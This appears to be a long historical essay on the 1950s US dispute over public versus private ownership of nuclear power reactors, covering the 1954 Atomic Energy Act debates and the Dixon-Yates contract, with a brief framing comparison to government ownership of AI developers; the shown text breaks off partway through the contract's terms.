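# Public or Private Power Reactors: The American Ownership Fight of the 1950s and Its Bearing on AI

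## Public and private electricity and the government's atomic monopoly before 1954

In the 1950s Americans fought over whether the federal government or investor-owned companies, which already sold most of the country's electricity, should build and own its nuclear power plants. Congress opened the field to private owners in 1954. The two sides also clashed over the Dixon-Yates power contract and the Gore-Holifield bill of 1956. Private ownership became the usual form, though not the only one. A similar choice has now come up for artificial intelligence, because some people want governments to own its developers or hold shares in them.

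The reactor fight grew out of the decades-old rivalry between public and private suppliers of electricity and the monopoly over atomic energy that the federal government held after the Second World War.

### How a power reactor works and where its cost lies

A power reactor is a reactor built mainly to generate electricity. Like the furnace in a coal plant, it produces heat that turns water into steam, which drives a turbine. In *Controlling the Atom*, Mazuzan and Walker (1984) describe a chain reaction in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a uranium 235 atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split further nuclei. In the most common design, a material such as ordinary water slows the neutrons, because slow neutrons are more likely to cause fission. Operators can stop the reaction by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons, and a coolant carries heat away from the fuel. Some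 neutrons also turn uranium 238, the more common form of the metal, into plutonium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. A production reactor is built mainly to make plutonium or other material for weapons.

Fissioning every atom in a pound of uranium 235 would yield about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat, compared with three or four from a pound of coal. A reactor therefore needs very little fuel, and even with the expense of processing uranium, fuel is a minor part of the cost of nuclear power. Most of the cost comes from building the plant, including the systems that control the reaction and contain its radioactive products, and from borrowing the money to build it. The owner has to pay for construction before selling any electricity, so the price of that electricity depends heavily on who is borrowing and on what terms.

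### The electricity business in 1954

Most Americans in 1954 bought their electricity from a private utility, an investor-owned company that usually had a local monopoly and regulated rates. The alternative was public power, which was supplied by federal agencies, states, cities or public districts. Herbert Marks's article on the new atomic law, *Public Power and Atomic Power Development*, compared the private and public shares of the country's generating capacity with those of 1932.

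| Who generated | 1932 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Private utilities | 75% | about 65% |
| Public systems and cooperatives | 4–5% | nearly 20% |
| Factories, mines and railroads, for their own use | 20% | about 15% |

Marks had been general counsel of the Atomic Energy Commission and, before that, a lawyer for two federal power agencies. His figures came from the Edison Electric Institute, the private utilities' trade association. Shares of electricity produced would differ somewhat from shares of capacity, but he said the trend would be much the same.

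The public column covers very different bodies. In Nebraska, state agencies supplied everyone and no private utility was left. Los Angeles ran a large city system. In the Northwest, the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency, sold power wholesale from Columbia River dams to customers that included private utilities. Rural cooperatives belonged to their member-customers and considered themselves private, but the private utilities counted them as public, and the cooperatives usually sided with public power in fights over national legislation.

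Generating plants, long-distance lines and local wires are cheapest when one system serves a whole territory. Public and private suppliers therefore competed for territories, seldom for individual customers, and when a town set up its own system, a company lost that town. This is why a change of fifteen percentage points in twenty-two years alarmed the private utilities, although they still had most of the market.

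### How federal dams enlarged public power

Cities such as Seattle and Tacoma had owned power systems long before the 1930s, and early in the century municipal systems held a considerably larger share of the market than the 5 percent they had in 1932. Public power's later growth came mainly from federal hydropower. The federal government's legal basis for selling electricity was its constitutional authority over navigable rivers. When it dammed a river to improve navigation, it acquired a property interest in the falling water and could use it to generate electricity for sale. It had no similar legal basis for selling electricity made from coal or oil.

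A federal dam did not by itself change who sold electricity. At Hoover Dam, the government divided the water power among the public and private agencies already in the area, which carried it to market over their own lines, so the territorial balance between them stayed roughly the same. Under Presidents Roosevelt and Truman, federal agencies built dams and also sold the power, and Congress told them which buyers to favor.

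Roosevelt (1932), in *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, had made the political argument for a federal role. State commissions were supposed to keep private monopolies' rates fair, but he thought the companies had often captured them. He argued that a community dissatisfied with its utility should be free to vote in a system of its own, and that this possibility would keep most companies honest, like a birch rod kept in the cupboard. Four government river projects, one in each quarter of the country, would serve as "a national yardstick to prevent extortion against the public," meaning public suppliers whose costs and prices people could use to judge those of private monopolies. He said that private capital should remain the general rule in the industry, and that it should even have the first opportunity to distribute power from government dams.

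One of the four sites was Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River in Alabama. The government had chosen it in 1917 for a plant to make nitrates for munitions, with a dam to power it, but the war ended before either was ready. *The TVA*, a 1970s article in American Heritage, describes what followed. Henry Ford offered $5 million for works that had cost the government $90 million. Senator George Norris, a Nebraska Republican, resisted private bids for the site and pushed for public development, but Presidents Coolidge and Hoover vetoed his bills. Roosevelt signed a similar bill on May 18, 1933. It created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation under three directors with nine-year terms, responsible for flood control, navigation and electric power along the whole river.

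The TVA sold much of its power wholesale to city systems and cooperatives, which resold it to households. Nearly all the hydroelectric laws of the period favored such buyers through a preference clause, which gave public agencies and cooperatives first claim on power the government sold. A related rule from 1920 favored public applicants for licenses to build dams, but the federal licensing commission used it only to decide between otherwise equal bids. Towns with no line to a dam could make little use of their right to buy its power, so Congress sometimes paid for federal transmission lines as well. Private utilities objected that these duplicated their own. The compromise was wheeling, under which a utility carried federal power over its lines to the preferred customers for a reasonable fee and the government did not build its own.

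Marks shows how these rules moved territory from private companies to public suppliers. Cheap federal power gave a town an alternative to the local company, which was frequently hostile to municipal systems. Loans and grants from the Public Works Administration, a New Deal agency, helped pay for local wires. Once the town had plans for its own system, the company faced competition in an area that could support only one supplier, and it sold out. The utilities sued to stop the federal loans and projects, and lost. The Rural Electrification Administration made low-interest loans to cooperatives, many of them in farm areas that private companies had neglected. By the mid-1950s cooperatives served more than half of the country's farms. Federal water power had grown from less than 1 percent of the national supply in 1932 to nearly 10 percent.

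Rates fell where the TVA competed. According to American Heritage, private companies in the South cut theirs by nearly half, and households in the valley came to use twice as much electricity as the national average. This is good evidence that a public competitor can bring private prices down, but much weaker evidence that public bodies produce electricity more cheaply, because the federal agencies paid no ordinary taxes and built with money from Congress. Marks lists rival explanations, including subsidy, naturally cheap water power and excessive private rates, but does not choose among them. Any public reactor meant as a yardstick would have the same problem.

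The expansion had slowed by the end of the war. After 1945 the TVA added no significant territory, and only a few public systems elsewhere did. Nebraska's agencies and the city of Sacramento bought out private companies in 1947, and Seattle bought its private competitor in 1951. Marks attributes much of the slowdown to Congress, which became less willing to authorize new federal dams while Truman was still president, although he concedes that a change in political climate may be too simple an explanation. President Eisenhower, who took office in 1953, openly opposed further federal expansion. Public power's share rose from about 17 percent in 1950 to nearly 20 percent in 1954, but most of the increase was TVA power for defense plants, above all the atomic plants in Tennessee and Kentucky. The public-power movement was maintaining its position, but it had no new source of cheap federal electricity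 in sight unless atomic energy became one.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The government already owned atomic energy. The Army had built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, and after the war Congress took almost a year to agree on a permanent arrangement, arguing mainly over whether control should be civilian or military. A few people argued that atomic energy, like water power, belonged to the public, but competitive atomic electricity was many years away and legislators put the matter aside. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

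Congress gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), title to all fissionable material in the country, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The AEC also became the sole owner of all facilities for producing such material, except research equipment too small to supply a bomb. Other users of atomic energy would need an AEC license, and the AEC could not license an activity that also produced fissionable material. A uranium power reactor always makes some plutonium, so neither a private utility nor a city could own one.

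Secrecy further restricted who could work in the field. Congress classified information about using fissionable material to produce power as "restricted data," the same category as information about making weapons. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. An engineer at a utility could not study the AEC's reactor work without a security clearance.

Legislators accepted the monopoly because uranium was scarce and because they wanted to keep the bomb out of other countries' hands until some international system of control existed. Electricity had little to do with their decision. Mazuzan and Walker point out that some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had spent their careers opposing big government, championed the monopoly. The Act lists "strengthening free competition in private enterprise" among its aims and was written with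 later revision in mind. Its one provision on selling electricity allowed the AEC to supply by-product power to "public or private utilities," with no preference for either. Even so, as Marks observed, the government now had a property interest in nuclear fuel much like its interest in the water behind a federal dam, and supporters of public power could extend their reasoning about the water to the fuel.

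The AEC had five commissioners, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent, and a general manager for daily operations. It took over from the Army at the end of 1946. Its first chairman, David Lilienthal, came directly from chairing the TVA. Lewis Strauss, a Wall Street financier, was also one of the original five and returned as chairman in 1953. The commissioners kept the Army's practice of hiring contractors to run government-owned plants. Union Carbide separated uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington. Private firms thus had years of experience running atomic plants that they could not own.

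Congress also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the AEC. It had nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either chamber belonging to the same party. The AEC had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed." Every bill that dealt primarily with atomic energy went to the committee, which, unlike other joint committees, could recommend legislation to Congress. Because most of the AEC's work was secret, few other legislators knew enough to challenge what the committee told them. Its members would later write the law that replaced the 1946 Act.

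### The company study groups of 1951

For its first several years the AEC did little about civilian electricity. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) reports that virtually all the country's atomic resources went to military purposes between 1946 and 1952. A small experimental reactor in Idaho produced its first electricity only in December 1951.

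Utility executives had been asking for access well before then. Lilienthal set up an advisory group under the president of Detroit Edison in 1947, and in 1949 the AEC let a committee under Philip Sporn, the head of a large private utility group, examine secret reactor information. The committee reported in March 1951 that nobody could yet judge whether reactors would become an important source of energy, or on what scale, but that the prospects justified strong interest from the industry. Lilienthal, a former head of the TVA who had left the AEC in 1950, was by then campaigning against the law he had administered. In a magazine article that June, he compared the government's control of industrial atomic energy to a Soviet state monopoly and called for the Act's repeal.

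In the summer of 1950, Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company made the proposal that led the AEC to act. Monsanto would design, build and run reactors at its own expense to make both electricity and plutonium. The electricity would cost too much to compete, but Monsanto would cover the difference by selling the plutonium to the government, which needed it for weapons. Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison made a similar offer that fall. In January 1951 the AEC announced an Industrial Participation Program, which opened its reactor data to a limited number of company engineers with security clearances.

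Four groups took part at first. *Physics Today* listed them that August in a news item, *Atomic Development by Industry*:

- Dow Chemical and Detroit Edison
- Commonwealth Edison and the Public Service Company of Northern Illinois
- Pacific Gas and Electric and the Bechtel Corporation
- Monsanto and the Union Electric Company of Missouri

Each company was to survey the AEC's reactor work, judge whether the company could feasibly design, build and operate a reactor, and identify the research still needed. The companies were also to give their opinion of industry's proper role, so the AEC was in effect asking for advice on policy as well as engineering.

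The groups studied quite different reactors. Monsanto's design used a graphite moderator and liquid-sodium cooling, while Dow and Detroit Edison worked on a breeder, which makes more fissionable material than it consumes. Most of the plans, including Monsanto's, relied on selling plutonium to the government. They called for private ownership, but they do not show that any company then expected to make money from electricity alone.

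The work still grew. *Industrial Atomic Power* (Physics Today, 1952) reported that the AEC had accepted a further $250,000 program of studies and development from Dow and Detroit Edison. The AEC also invited a second round of groups that year. The Joint Committee's staff, in a 400-page compendium titled "Atomic Power and Private Enterprise," found strong interest among companies and concluded that the 1946 Act was too rigid for commercial development. Public power agencies took no part in the studies until late in 1953. Marks could not say whether they lacked initiative or money, or had received a cool reception from the AEC. By the time they joined, the Joint Committee had held a month of hearings on opening atomic power to private companies.

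## What the advocates of public and of private reactors argued

On May 26, 1953, the Joint Committee published a policy statement in which the AEC asked Congress to let companies and other groups outside the government own and run power reactors and lease or buy the fuel. In the statement, which Physics Today printed in full, the commissioners called competitive nuclear power a goal of national importance and expected these groups to help reach it. They also offered more liberal patent rights, and research in government laboratories for particular private projects.

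The companies wanted much the same. According to Marks, they hoped to work on a genuinely private basis instead of as "hired hands of the Government," and accepted that safety and security required a federal license. Public power groups first asked Congress to wait. They thought it was too early to open the field because the technology was immature and the political and economic questions needed more study. Meanwhile, they wanted the AEC to continue its own reactor research. Representatives Chet Holifield of California and Melvin Price of Illinois, both Democrats on the Joint Committee, took this position in the separate views they attached to the committee's report on the 1954 bill.

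The two sides were arguing about an industry that did not yet exist. All four of the original company study groups had concluded that nobody could soon build a reactor that would pay for itself by selling electricity alone. But the industry might become very large. Forecasters expected the country's generating capacity to reach about 400 million kilowatts by 1975, and the head of the AEC's reactor division thought nuclear plants might account for as much as 100 million kilowatts by 1975 to 1980. One careful study's estimates of nuclear capacity in 1965 ranged from 1 million to 13 million kilowatts.

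### Who had paid for atomic energy

In a Senate debate on July 14, 1954, Senator Clinton Anderson, a New Mexico Democrat on the Joint Committee, put the public investment in atomic energy at $12 billion, with $2 billion spent to get it started and another $10 billion to make it a great industry (Congressional Record, 1954). He argued that citizens had some right to the power because they had paid this money, and that Congress could protect that right by keeping some control over its development.

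Holifield had been harsher the year before, when he accused "self-serving" industrialists of trying to turn the atomic program into a profit-making venture at the taxpayers' expense. He predicted that the companies already holding AEC contracts would get most or all of the benefit. He and other critics called the plan a giveaway.

Gordon Dean, then the AEC's chairman, answered on June 4, 1953, in a speech to the Edison Electric Institute, whose members stood to gain from the change. He said the AEC would only let others own reactors they had built and paid for themselves, and materials they had bought or made. It would not give away or sell any of its own plants. He thought it ridiculous for one federal agency to try to shut everyone else out of a promising field forever.

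Dean's reply is sound for buildings and fuel, but it leaves out knowledge, the part of the public investment that a utility most needed. A company with security clearances could study the results of years of government experiments, and under the AEC's plan it could have a government laboratory work on problems in its design. President Eisenhower proposed in 1954 that companies pay adequate prices for materials and services. Those payments would cover new help from the AEC, but not the research it had already done.

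The public side's argument had a weakness too. The government had spent most of the $12 billion on weapons and could not get it back by keeping companies out of the electricity business. Past spending also did not show which arrangement would serve taxpayers best from then on. It was a good reason to charge companies for what they received, or to make them share it with others, but a much weaker reason for a permanent federal monopoly.

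### Enriched uranium and falling water

Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, also a Democrat, asked Anderson whether uranium and plutonium, refined at public expense, belonged to the people any less than the water in a flowing stream. Anderson answered that in general they were neither more nor less a public resource than falling water. Gore asked because the atomic bill then lacked the preference clause usual in water-power laws, and the comparison was an argument for adding one.

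Marks found the comparison between uranium and water plausible because the government already owned the fuel. The case for treating the two alike rested on that history of ownership, since private companies had always exploited other natural resources, such as coal and oil, and enriched uranium is a manufactured product.

Dams and reactors also differed in scarcity. Good dam sites are limited in number, and once a company holds one, no city can build there, so a rule about who gets priority matters a great deal. Marks wrote that the number of reactors is limited only by the market for power and the supply of nuclear fuel. He expected fuel to become so plentiful that licensing a company's reactor would not keep a city from building its own, and public agencies would have no need to invoke a preference when they applied for licenses.

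This is a strong objection to the analogy, but territory was scarce even if reactors were not. A city could use a reactor only if it already had customers or was prepared to take them from a company. With equal access to reactors, public and private suppliers would probably keep about the shares they had, as Marks himself expected. Supporters of public power who hoped to repeat the growth of the 1930s therefore needed large federal plants that could sell cheap electricity to new public systems.

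Holifield and Price also proposed a measure short of public ownership, which would have required private holders of commercial reactor licenses to accept all the conditions that the Federal Power Act placed on private dam owners. Under that law a license lasted at most fifty years, after which the government could take over the project by paying the owner's net investment. The proposal failed. Marks doubted that it would have kept private companies out of atomic power, because they were by then applying for dam licenses despite disliking these conditions.

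### Private initiative and the federal budget

Eisenhower set out the case for private reactors in a message of February 17, 1954, which Davis (2013), in *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*, quotes at length. Economic atomic power was now in sight, the president wrote, and reaching it was largely a matter of more research and of conditions in which enterprise could flourish. Individual initiative and competition would bring "the greatest efficiency and progress at the least cost to the public." He wanted the industry to develop in as normal a manner as possible and to become self-sufficient. He asked Congress for five changes:

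- fewer restrictions on owning or leasing fissionable material and the facilities that could produce it
- private manufacture, ownership and operation of reactors under AEC licenses
- authority for the AEC to set minimum safety and security rules
- AEC materials and services for licensees in the industry's early stages, at prices meant to compensate the government adequately
- wider rights to private patents, with a temporary duty to license essential inventions to others

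He also pointed out that companies were already studying reactors, largely at their own expense, and seemed ready to do much more if they could invest in them. The number of study groups had grown from the original four to twelve by early 1954, according to *Part IV*, the reactor chapter of a government progress report. These groups were evidence that industry was interested, but weaker evidence of how much of their own money companies would risk on construction.

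In May 1953, for example, North American Aviation announced that it had designed an atomic power plant and was ready to build a $10 million pilot version. Its chairman, J. H. Kindelberger, said the company did not intend to sell electricity and was "in the market for customers." Fourteen months later the AEC announced that it and the company would share the cost of a $10 million experimental reactor, which used sodium for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. Holl and colleagues describe this as a private project that the government largely financed.

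On March 31, 1953, the National Security Council, the president's senior body for foreign and military policy, adopted the administration's policy on nuclear power. Its members agreed that private ownership should become legal, but they expected the government to remain responsible for long-term research. Owners would bear the financial risks of their plants. Holl and colleagues report that Eisenhower doubted industry would take part without large subsidies, although he believed nuclear power would come sooner if it did. The AEC also doubted that companies would invest heavily in long-term research. The administration thus expected private firms to speed up a program that the government would still have to support, which was a more modest view than the language of the 1954 message suggested.

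Democrats in Congress replied that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear energy only through a strong government program. Backers of six federal reactors later tied this argument to the Cold War. The public side could point out that companies would choose projects with a foreseeable return, while a firm might spend money on the remaining technical problems for years without earning anything. The private side could answer that a government program would have one group of managers choosing all the designs, whereas separate companies would try different ones and lose their own money on a bad choice. Companies had less reason to choose carefully, however, whenever the AEC paid most of the bill.

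Tight budgets gave advocates of private reactors another argument. The administration wanted civilian nuclear power but did not want to spend much on it, and had already dropped a reactor for an aircraft carrier as too expensive. When Eisenhower signed the new law on August 30, he said in *Statement by the President* (1954) that its provisions were designed to eventually relieve the taxpayer of the enormous cost of the commercial side of atomic energy.

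But taxpayers or electricity customers could bear much of the cost of private reactor research. As Marks explained, private utilities could count experimental work as an operating expense and deduct it from their taxable income. With the federal corporate tax rate at 52 percent, each dollar spent this way reduced a profitable company's tax by 52 cents. If state regulators let the company raise its rates to cover the expense, its customers paid instead. Most city systems and cooperatives could do neither. They sold power at cost and built up no reserves for research, while federal agencies had to ask Congress for appropriations. A rule against federal subsidies for any reactor would therefore have favored private utilities.

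The first company plans relied on plutonium sales, which could also become a subsidy. The AEC said in its 1953 statement that it wanted plants that could survive without these sales. Some people in industry were also uneasy about them, because the government was the only possible buyer and would one day have enough plutonium for defense. After that, further purchases would only support the plants' owners. Others suggested a contract under which the government would pay a fixed sum if it stopped buying, which would have shifted the company's largest commercial risk to the taxpayer.

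### What a lower public price would prove

Supporters of public power wanted federal reactors partly as a yardstick for private companies' costs. Because the technology was new, state commissions would otherwise have little except a company's own figures to judge by. Private utilities objected that the comparison would be unfair because a public agency could borrow more cheaply and paid lower taxes.

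To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that a 100,000-kilowatt reactor costs $50 million to build and runs 80 percent of the time. A year has 8,760 hours, so the plant produces 100,000 × 8,760 × 0.8, or about 700 million, kilowatt-hours a year. To cover the cost of construction, its owner has to collect a yearly capital charge, which is a percentage of that cost. The charge includes interest, any profit for shareholders, taxes, and an allowance for replacing the plant when it wears out.

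At 14 percent, a private utility's charge would be $7 million a year, or 10 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour. At 7 percent, a public agency's would be $3.5 million, or 5 mills. Fuel, wages and repairs would add the same amount to both. The table uses illustrative figures to show one way the two charges could arise.

| Yearly charge on a $50 million plant | Private utility | Public agency |
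|---|---|---|
| Interest and return to investors | 6% ($3.0 million) | 3% ($1.5 million) |
| Taxes, or payments in place of taxes | 5% ($2.5 million) | 1% ($0.5 million) |
| Depreciation and insurance | 3% ($1.5 million) | 3% ($1.5 million) |
| Total | 14% ($7.0 million) | 7% ($3.5 million) |
| Charge per kilowatt-hour | 10 mills | 5 mills |

The public and private owners have the same reactor and run it equally well, but the private owner has to charge twice as much for capital. The public owner's lower taxes account for almost 3 mills of the difference, and its lower financing costs account for a little more than 2.

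Two private power groups, Middle South Utilities and the Southern Company, argued in April 1954 that such a difference does not show who does the better job. They were offering to build a coal plant for the AEC, the proposal that became the Dixon-Yates contract. In their letter, which Anderson had printed in the Congressional Record, they wrote that private industry could not hope to compete with government credit, freedom from taxation and certain subsidies, but could perform at least as well as the government. On this view the whole 5 mills comes from taxpayers, because someone else has to make up the missing taxes, and lenders accept a low rate from the government only because it will repay them even if the reactor fails.

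The public side had answers on both taxes and credit. A Memphis newspaper editorial that Gore read to the Senate conceded that critics could find a subsidy in the TVA's plants, but only a fractional one, mainly because federal property was exempt from federal taxes. Cheap credit could count as a real saving, since a whole nation can bear the failure of one plant more easily than a company's shareholders can, and a monopoly's customers should not have to pay investors more than necessary. Private utilities also had tax advantages. Marks mentions rapid amortization, which let a company write off a plant faster than usual and so postpone some of its taxes.

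Anderson and Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, a Democrat who defended the coal plant, nearly agreed on how to treat taxes when comparing public and private power. Fulbright asked whether taxes and interest that the TVA avoided only because the government owned it were different from other costs. Anderson said that people should separate differences in operating efficiency from differences in tax, and noted that when the government buys guns or tanks, the price already includes the manufacturer's taxes. But he would not leave the company's federal income tax out of the comparison, because the contract would require the government to reimburse that tax without knowing in advance how large it would be.

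The tax part of the gap saves the country as a whole nothing, because when the public plant's customers pay less, other taxpayers pay more or receive less from the government. The credit part is harder to judge, because it depends on who bears the loss if the plant fails. In the coal plant offer, the companies asked for a fixed charge of $8.775 million a year on facilities costing $107.25 million. That is about 8 percent before taxes, even though the charge also covered a little fuel. The companies explained that a 25-year government contract lowered their risk, so they could borrow a larger share of the money than regulators would normally allow. A private owner with the government behind it could therefore get some of the advantage of public credit, since the cheap money came from the government's promise to pay and did not depend on who owned the plant.

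The arithmetic also shows why price can be a misleading yardstick. At a 7 percent charge, a public agency could spend $100 million on the reactor, twice as much as the private company, and still have a capital charge of only 10 mills. Customers could not tell from the price that the agency had spent an extra $50 million. A fair comparison would have to cover construction cost, hours of operation, fuel and staff, and treat taxes and interest separately. A public builder that opened its accounts could still make this comparison possible, which would be valuable to a state commission that had never seen the cost of a reactor.

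A public agency might also set its price without much regard to cost. In 1955 the AEC offered electricity from a small experimental reactor at West Milton, New York, at 3 mills per kilowatt-hour. Marks observed that this price was roughly the value of surplus power that a buyer could not rely on, and that it bore no relation to the high cost of producing the electricity. The British government planned reactors that would make both plutonium and electricity. It could bring the stated cost of the electricity down to that of conventional power by assigning the plutonium an arbitrarily high value.

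Neither form of finance would have made the illustrative reactor competitive with coal in the Tennessee Valley. The reactor would have cost $500 per kilowatt, and the proposed coal plant about $165. If the coal plant ran 80 percent of the time, the companies' offer works out to about 4 mills per kilowatt-hour before taxes, including fuel. For the reactor, the public agency's capital charge alone is 5 mills. Cheap public money could matter more in places such as New England, where ordinary power was expensive. Anderson thought nuclear plants in New England might one day match the Northwest's hydroelectric rates and slow New England's loss of industry.

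### The head start of a few companies

The public side also argued that if Congress opened atomic power to private companies early, a few firms would dominate it. Marks thought the 1951 study groups' head start already helped the private side in Congress, because the groups' members knew enough about the technology to speak confidently about what form the law should take.

Eisenhower accepted part of this argument. In his February message he warned that companies with access to the government's program might build a patent monopoly and shut out newcomers. He proposed requiring owners of essential patents to license them to others for at least five years, until more firms had entered the field.

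The remedy had two limits. A patent license gives a newcomer the right to use an invention, but not the unpatented skill that engineers acquire by working on reactors. The duty to share could also expire before there was a commercial market, since Holl and colleagues write that none of the AEC's reactor projects at the end of 1953 promised significant civilian power within the decade.

Defenders of private ownership could reply that a federal monopoly was the most concentrated arrangement possible, and that city systems could own reactors without developing them. Marks found that equipment manufacturers were offering reactors to both public and private systems, just as they did with ordinary generators. This was a good answer to the fear that public systems would be unable to obtain reactors, but it did not address the price they might have to pay if only two or three manufacturers could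 build them.

### The fear of an atomic TVA

Opponents of federal reactors warned that the reactors would lead to an "atomic TVA," a federal agency that would begin with experiments and end up selling electricity across a region. Eisenhower had once called the TVA an example of creeping socialism, and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss shared the president's preference for private reactors. Opponents argued that a government should not compete with its own citizens, especially when their taxes supported their competitor. Utilities took the threat seriously because, as the capital charges in the example show, a company could run its plant as well as the government did and still lose its customers.

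Marks described how such an expansion might happen. The AEC could build large reactors that made both fissionable material and electricity, and classify the electricity as a by-product. It could then price the power competitively, as the British did. If the government also encouraged towns to set up new public systems, as it had in the 1930s, public power might start to grow again, taking business from private companies. He called this highly conjectural and thought it unlikely under Eisenhower. But what the utilities feared had already happened once, with federal dams.

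Defenders of public power rejected the charge of socialism. A town that voted to own its power system was also made up of citizens, and it wasn't necessarily left-wing. Nebraska, where the power supply was entirely public, was heavily Republican. Senator Robert Taft, a leading conservative, reportedly said that rural electric cooperatives were as American as the Fourth of July.

The two sides disagreed about less than their slogans suggested. The administration explicitly disapproved of the growth of federal power agencies and said that local communities should choose between public and private supply. Anderson had supported the TVA throughout his career, but he told the Senate that he generally preferred private capital to do the job where it was available. A city-owned reactor could fit either position, but large reactors that the federal government built and owned to sell electricity could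 not.

### The points on which the sides parted

Nobody could settle the remaining disagreements in 1954 because nobody had built a commercial reactor. The two sides disagreed about whether reactors would be developed faster by a federal program with steady appropriations, as the public side believed, or by several companies working on different designs, as the private side believed. They also disagreed about how to divide the cost and the risk among taxpayers, electricity customers and shareholders. Both sides worried about concentrated power, but the public side was more afraid of a few manufacturers and the private monopolies that bought from them, while the private side was more afraid of a federal agency that could undersell everyone.

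The fourth disagreement was about safety and accountability, though private companies did not ask to be exempt from safety rules. The policy that the AEC and the National Security Council adopted in 1953 would gradually give state authorities more responsibility for the safety of operating reactors and make owners financially responsible for their plants "in keeping with normal industrial practice." This treated reactors much like other industrial equipment, when operators had almost no experience of running one near a city.

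Anderson wanted more openness than the bill seemed to offer. He told the Senate that monopoly could easily arise in this field and that the AEC should hold a public hearing before it granted a license. The AEC's new agreement with North American Aviation had alarmed him because he learned of it from a press announcement and believed nobody else on the Joint Committee had known either. Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, an Iowa Republican and former chairman of the committee, answered that the agreement was a contract, not a license. For commercial licenses, he said, the bill already required four weeks of published notice and a hearing if any interested party asked for one. Anderson replied that people could not ask for a hearing on a plan they had never heard of, and he doubted the published notice would reach them.

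Gore asked what would stop the White House from overruling the commissioners with a telephone call. His question and Anderson's complaint were both about the conduct of a public agency, and federal ownership of reactors would not by itself have resolved either. An AEC that owned the country's power reactors would have inspected its own reactors for safety, and much of its work would have remained secret. Private ownership would have separated the operator from the inspector, but the AEC would still have had to both inspect the new industry and help it succeed.

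## The Dixon-Yates contract

The Dixon-Yates contract of 1954 was an agreement to build a coal plant. It became part of the reactor fight because the plant's electricity would be bought by the AEC, which was about to start licensing private reactors. The AEC would not use the electricity itself. It signed because the White House wanted an alternative to another TVA plant. Congress authorized the purchase in the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which also opened reactors to private owners. Gore, Anderson and Wayne Morse of Oregon had held up that bill with days of speeches, which The Charlotte News (1954) covered that July.

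### How the AEC came to buy power for Memphis

Memphis got its electricity from the TVA and needed more every year. The TVA wanted to meet the demand with a steam plant of about 450,000 kilowatts at Fulton, Tennessee, on the Mississippi upriver from Memphis. The U.S. Court of Claims' *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States* (1959), the first ruling in a later lawsuit over the contract, recounts that both houses of Congress refused in 1952 to fund a start on the plant. Truman put it in his last budget, but Joseph Dodge, Eisenhower's budget director, took it out. In the fall of 1953 Dodge turned the TVA down again.

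Gordon Clapp, the head of the TVA, responded that without Fulton the TVA should cut its deliveries to the AEC to serve its other customers. The AEC took about half of the TVA's electricity, according to *The President's Remarkable Firmness*, a July 1954 article in The New Republic. About a million kilowatts went to the AEC's plant at Paducah, Kentucky.

Clapp's answer gave the Budget Bureau, which drew up the president's budget, a way to avoid building Fulton. If a private company supplied the AEC, the TVA could use the power this freed up to supply Memphis. On December 2, 1953, Dodge asked Strauss and the AEC's general manager to look into this. Private utilities had already made two long-term contracts to supply atomic plants.

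The AEC was reluctant. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co* (1961) describes a meeting in January 1954 at which Kenneth Nichols, the AEC's incoming general manager, objected that private power would cost more than the TVA's and might arrive late. He thought that if Memphis was short of power, the city or the TVA should buy it. On January 20, utility executives pointed out that nobody else near Paducah would want the new plant's output if the AEC ever needed less, so the planners moved the project about 200 miles, to the Memphis area. Edgar Dixon, the president of Middle South Utilities, suggested that the TVA sign the contract, since it would receive the power, but the officials preferred that the AEC sign it.

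Under the final plan, a new private company would build the plant at West Memphis, Arkansas, across the river from Memphis. It would deliver 600,000 kilowatts to the TVA at the middle of the Mississippi, and the AEC would pay for it. The new electricity nominally replaced what the AEC drew from the TVA, but the TVA would use it in Memphis and go on supplying the AEC at Paducah from its existing plant. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee compared the arrangement to "directing the US Wild Life Service to run a brewery."

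### The price and the president's order

Dixon persuaded Eugene Yates, chairman of the Southern Company, to join him, and they submitted their first offer on February 25. Analysts from the AEC and the TVA calculated that the offer would cost over $7 million more a year than the Fulton plant. The head of the Federal Power Commission's power bureau agreed that the companies' figures were too high. The companies made a second offer in April, and Anderson and Fulbright debated its terms in July.

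The New Republic put the extra cost of the private plant at about $4.5 million a year, which would come to $112.5 million over 25 years. If that figure included the company's federal taxes, some of the money would have returned to the Treasury, but the AEC would still have had to pay the full amount from its own budget.

On June 16, Eisenhower authorized the AEC to negotiate a contract based on the second offer. The magazine reported that three of the five commissioners opposed this as unsound but had decided to be "good soldiers." The magazine was hostile to the contract and did not name the three, but its report is consistent with Nichols's objections in January and with the Supreme Court's later statement that the AEC had been reluctant throughout the negotiations.

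Holifield argued that the president had only the specific powers over the AEC that the Atomic Energy Act gave him, and so could not overrule a majority of the independent commission. Gore therefore had a recent case in mind when he asked the Senate in July about a telephone call from the White House.

The lack of open bidding also drew criticism. A rival group led by Von Tresckow made its own offer on May 27, but the Budget Bureau had already recommended the Dixon-Yates proposal to the president. Officials did study the rival offer and showed congressional leaders a comparison of both proposals with Fulton. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, recommended advertising the contract and awarding it by competition.

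In August the Democratic national chairman, Stephen Mitchell, said Eisenhower had personally ordered the award to a firm in which a close friend, the golfer Bobby Jones, had an interest. In *The President's News Conference*, Eisenhower (1954) defended Jones's integrity and said he had of course approved the recommendations. He invited reporters to get "the complete record" from the Budget Bureau and the AEC.

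### The terms and the Joint Committee's two votes

The AEC signed the contract on November 11, 1954. The other party was the Mississippi Valley Generating Company, which Dixon's and Yates's companies had formed for the purpose. Its main terms were these:

- The company would build a plant costing about $107 million and supply 600,000 kilowatts for 25 years.
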